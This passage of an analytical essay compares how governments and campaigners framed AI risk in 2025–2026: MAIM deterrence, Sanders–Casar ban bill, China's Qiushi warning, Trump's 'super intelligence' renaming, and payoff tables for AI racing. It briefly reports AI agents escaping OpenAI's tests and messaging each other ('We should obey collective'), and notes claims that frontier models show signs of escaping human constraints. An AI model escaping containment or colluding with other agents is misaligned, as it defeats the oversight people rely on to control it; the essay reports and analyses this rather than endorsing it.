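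The Trump administration adopted the Manhattan Project comparison without the commission's goal. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy would combine its supercomputers with the government's scientific data to train AI models for research and build agents to test hypotheses, in fields including biotechnology, nuclear fusion and new materials. The programme's stated aim is to use AI in science, not to build superintelligence.

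In 2023 leaders mentioned nuclear war to show how bad AI could be. Trump's order used the atomic bomb project, which it treated as a triumph, to show how hard Americans should work on AI. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, compared competition over AI with the space race. Almost nobody died in that race, and the Americans won it by landing people on the Moon.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

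Four months after the commission's report, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would probably end in a dangerous confrontation. Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers. The paper proposed relying on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

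The argument runs as follows.

1. One country starts a project to build superintelligence before anybody else.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival whatever happens. If the builder loses control of the AI, everyone may die. If the builder keeps control, it can dominate the others.
3. The rivals therefore try to disable the project. They might begin with covert sabotage that spoils the training of a model, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.
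4. The builder foresees this and holds back, and its rivals hold back for the same reason.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this deterrence is already emerging, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack, keeping data centres away from cities and agreeing on ways to verify what the other side is doing. They call extreme escalation the "typical outcome" of an American superintelligence project. The worst outcome they foresee is "omnicide", the death of everyone. In one path to escalation, the American project pulls ahead of China and keeps control of an AI that is improving itself, but stops short of a superweapon. China would then have both a reason and the means to attack.

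Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a government following MAIM would attack first, because of what a rival might soon be able to do. That is closer to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, or the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025. Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme, and Iran kept inspectors out of its enrichment plants. Both cases suggest that an attack may delay a project but make it harder to monitor.

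A simple calculation shows why misjudgement would be so dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that a rival's project will end in disaster for a country, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of attacking the project. An attack looks worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, the rival should attack once *p* passes 20 per cent. If the builder thinks *p* is 10 per cent and the rival thinks it is 30, the builder will carry on, sure that nobody has reason to attack, and the rival will attack. Radar can detect missiles in flight, though it has given false alarms, but no instrument measures how close a laboratory is to superintelligence. Inspections could bring the two estimates closer together, so a stable MAIM would need much of the verification that an arms control treaty needs.

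The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* makes a related objection about escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, leaving "a dangerously unstable situation". Most people concerned about AI safety want this security for other reasons. Bombing also can't destroy an algorithm that researchers already know, or every copy of a model's weights.

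The same paper reasonably does not count MAIM as a form of racing, since mutual threats are supposed to slow both sides down. Hendrycks and his co-authors can also reply that the incentives behind MAIM exist whether or not anyone approves of them. A government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence probably would consider sabotage. MAIM is therefore more convincing as an account of what might happen than as a system governments should rely on.

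The proposal marked a change for Hendrycks. When he released the 2023 statement, he praised the world's cooperation on nuclear risk and wanted a similar effort for AI. Less than two years later, his main nuclear model was deterrence between hostile powers. Schmidt's position had also changed since October 2023, when he proposed a scientific panel like the IPCC. Both men still feared the technology, and their strategy still included cooperation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but they had changed their view of what governments would do about the danger. With the United States and China competing openly, a plan based on mutual fear may have seemed more realistic than one based on trust.

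### Bans without the bomb

Other campaigners went further than the 2023 signatories and made less use of nuclear history. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, once America's most senior military officer, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

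The preamble lists fears ranging from loss of work and liberty to loss of control and human extinction, but it does not mention nuclear war or pandemics. Perhaps people calling for a prohibition have less need of those comparisons, because they have to explain what is wrong with the thing they want banned. The 2023 signatories were asking for a share of attention, which raised the question of what else deserved it.

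Senator Bernie Sanders's March 2026 bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026), would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The bill opens by citing warnings from Hinton, Bengio and AI executives, along with the 2023 pause letter and the October 2025 statement.

On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced a broader bill. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and a search for international agreements. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks,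 or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Including AI that only matches human abilities makes the ban much wider than its name suggests.

The summary mentions nuclear weapons once, in a passage about punishment. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar call similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This comparison is modest because it only requires that secretly building a superintelligence be as serious a crime as secretly building a bomb, not that AI and nuclear war be equally likely or equally deadly. The proposed agency would monitor AI systems and supervise the destruction of forbidden ones, and its designers do not present it as a copy of the IAEA.

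Sanders's office describes disease as a way AI could cause mass death. It says people have used AI to create new viruses, which shows that AI could help make biological weapons that might kill tens of millions. Neither document uses the word "extinction". To show that the danger is real, Sanders relies mostly on the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests that summer, and his office quotes messages the agents sent each other, including "We should obey collective". In 2023 politicians had no such incident to describe, so they used a frightening example from elsewhere.

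According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), it was unclear how much support the bill would get, but the announcement showed that Sanders saw an appetite for much more aggressive policy. The bill has not become law.

### China's warning about human survival

Chinese officials have also begun to discuss loss of control more openly. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed extracts from an interview with AI researcher Zeng Yi about the call for a prohibition, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". It noted that the views might not be the newspaper's own. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that extinction warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

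The strongest words came in November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, models might develop goals that conflict with what people expect, and there might even be major risks that "threaten human survival". *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in an extract on 27 November.

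Qing does not compare AI with nuclear war or a pandemic. Qing mentions public health only as a fairly uncontroversial area for countries to cooperate on, and mainly likens AI to a "thousand-li horse", a legendary fast horse that people must learn to ride. Qing also rejects the idea of an institutional model, arguing that AI is unlike any existing technology and there is "no mature governance experience" to copy.

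That argument suits China's interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave five countries a privileged position, and Qing complains about small clubs of states that impose export controls and exclude the developing world. Qing prefers the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China helped found in Shanghai in 2026. The remedies are much milder than the warning. They include shared research, early-warning systems and "red lines", but no inspectors and no halt to development. The sentence about survival is one of several on security and follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. It is good evidence that an influential party journal considers the subject respectable, but weak evidence that the Chinese government would accept limits on its own laboratories.

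### Trump and "super intelligence"

By contrast, on 21 September 2026 President Trump mocked people who had said that everyone would be dead, and insisted that robots would not attack humans any time soon (Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026)). That month he also called concerns about AI safety a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*, and said that a president with a high IQ was the only guardrail needed.

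The next day he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he promised to encourage the technology, rejected global control of it and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order making the change official on 29 September.

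Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'* that researchers had used the term for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, while Trump's order applies it to AI in general, which presumably includes programs that sort email. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and Trump wants to encourage super intelligence, but they mean different things by the term. The new usage also leaves people without a convenient word for the systems that worry them most.

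The remarks on AI that reporters quoted from the UN speech describe AI as a race to win and don't compare it with a bomb or a disease. A year earlier, also at the UN, Trump had proposed using AI to check whether countries were obeying the treaty that bans biological weapons.

Trump's policy towards China was less consistent than his rhetoric. Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026)). The two leaders then agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to use Trump's new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)).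 By 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on safety and had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

| Text or speech | Main fear | Nuclear weapons or pandemics | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, November 2024 | China gets general AI first | Manhattan Project as institutional model | Race |
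| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025 | A rival's superintelligence, or loss of control of it | Mutual assured destruction as model | Deter by threat of sabotage |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Harms up to extinction | None | Prohibit for now |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Losing the technological lead | Manhattan Project as measure of effort | Build AI for science |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Disempowerment, mass death | Nuclear crimes as measure for penalties, bioweapons as pathway | Ban and pause |
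| Trump at the UN, September 2026 | Losing the race | None in the reported remarks on AI | Encourage |
| Qing, November 2026 | Harms up to a threat to human survival | None | Cooperate through the UN |

None of these texts ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the 2023 signatories did. Sanders and Qing both describe a catastrophe without making the comparison, and the two American government texts that mention nuclear history use it to argue for building faster. These texts have different authors and purposes from the 2023 speeches, so they are not a fair sample of how official talk has changed.

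### Is the competition an arms race?

Reporters often describe the rivalry in military terms. In *AI arms race takes centre stage*, Ghobrial (2026) wrote that no amount of pageantry at the Trump-Xi summit could hide an arms race for global dominance of AI.

Some specialists reject the term "arms race" for AI. In 2021 the defence analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that the term normally describes rivals expanding their forces or military budgets unusually fast in response to each other, and that spending on military AI did not fit that description. Most AI is a commercial product. When a Chinese hospital gets better at reading scans, American patients lose nothing and may gain if the method spreads. Chinese laboratories also let anyone download the weights of powerful models, which no country does with its missile designs.

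Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race for strategic advantage could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder, even if no race was under way. The history of the German bomb programme suggests that they were right to worry. A government that believes its rival is racing will speed up, which gives the rival real evidence of a race.

People who defend the phrase can accept nearly all of this about ordinary AI, because their argument concerns superintelligence, which might give one country a decisive military advantage. Companies may be developing it for profit, but a rival's generals would care about what it could do. The US government's export controls on chips show that it already treats the most advanced AI as a matter of national security. An arms race is dangerous because each side fears falling behind, and they can have that fear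 even if the military isn't funding the work.

Whether racing is rational depends more on the chance of catastrophe than on the comparison with nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values winning at 10, losing at 0, and mutual restraint at 6. A catastrophe subtracts 100 from everyone's total, whoever causes it. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win, and their haste makes a catastrophe 1.6 times as likely as if only one raced.

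| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | Choice | Result if rival holds back | Result if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Hold back | 6 | −1 |
| 1% | Race | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| 5% | Hold back | 6 | −5 |
| 5% | Race | 4.5 | −3.4 |

When the chance is 1 per cent, a country does better to race whether or not its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Only an agreement with penalties could stop them. When the chance is 5 per cent, a country should race only if its rival does. Penalties then matter less, because neither side wants to race first.

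With these invented numbers, starting a race stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches about 3.6 per cent. Above about 7.4 per cent, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races, because the extra danger outweighs its chance of winning. Hinton's guess of 10 to 20 per cent for human extinction is higher than both. A president who considers the danger a hoax would put it near zero and race, while one who shared Hinton's view would hold back whatever China did. A president who put the chance at 5 per cent would mainly need to know that China was holding back, an assurance that Baruch and Gromyko never found a way to give each other. That president would have reason to value a regular channel to Beijing even if it produced no treaty.
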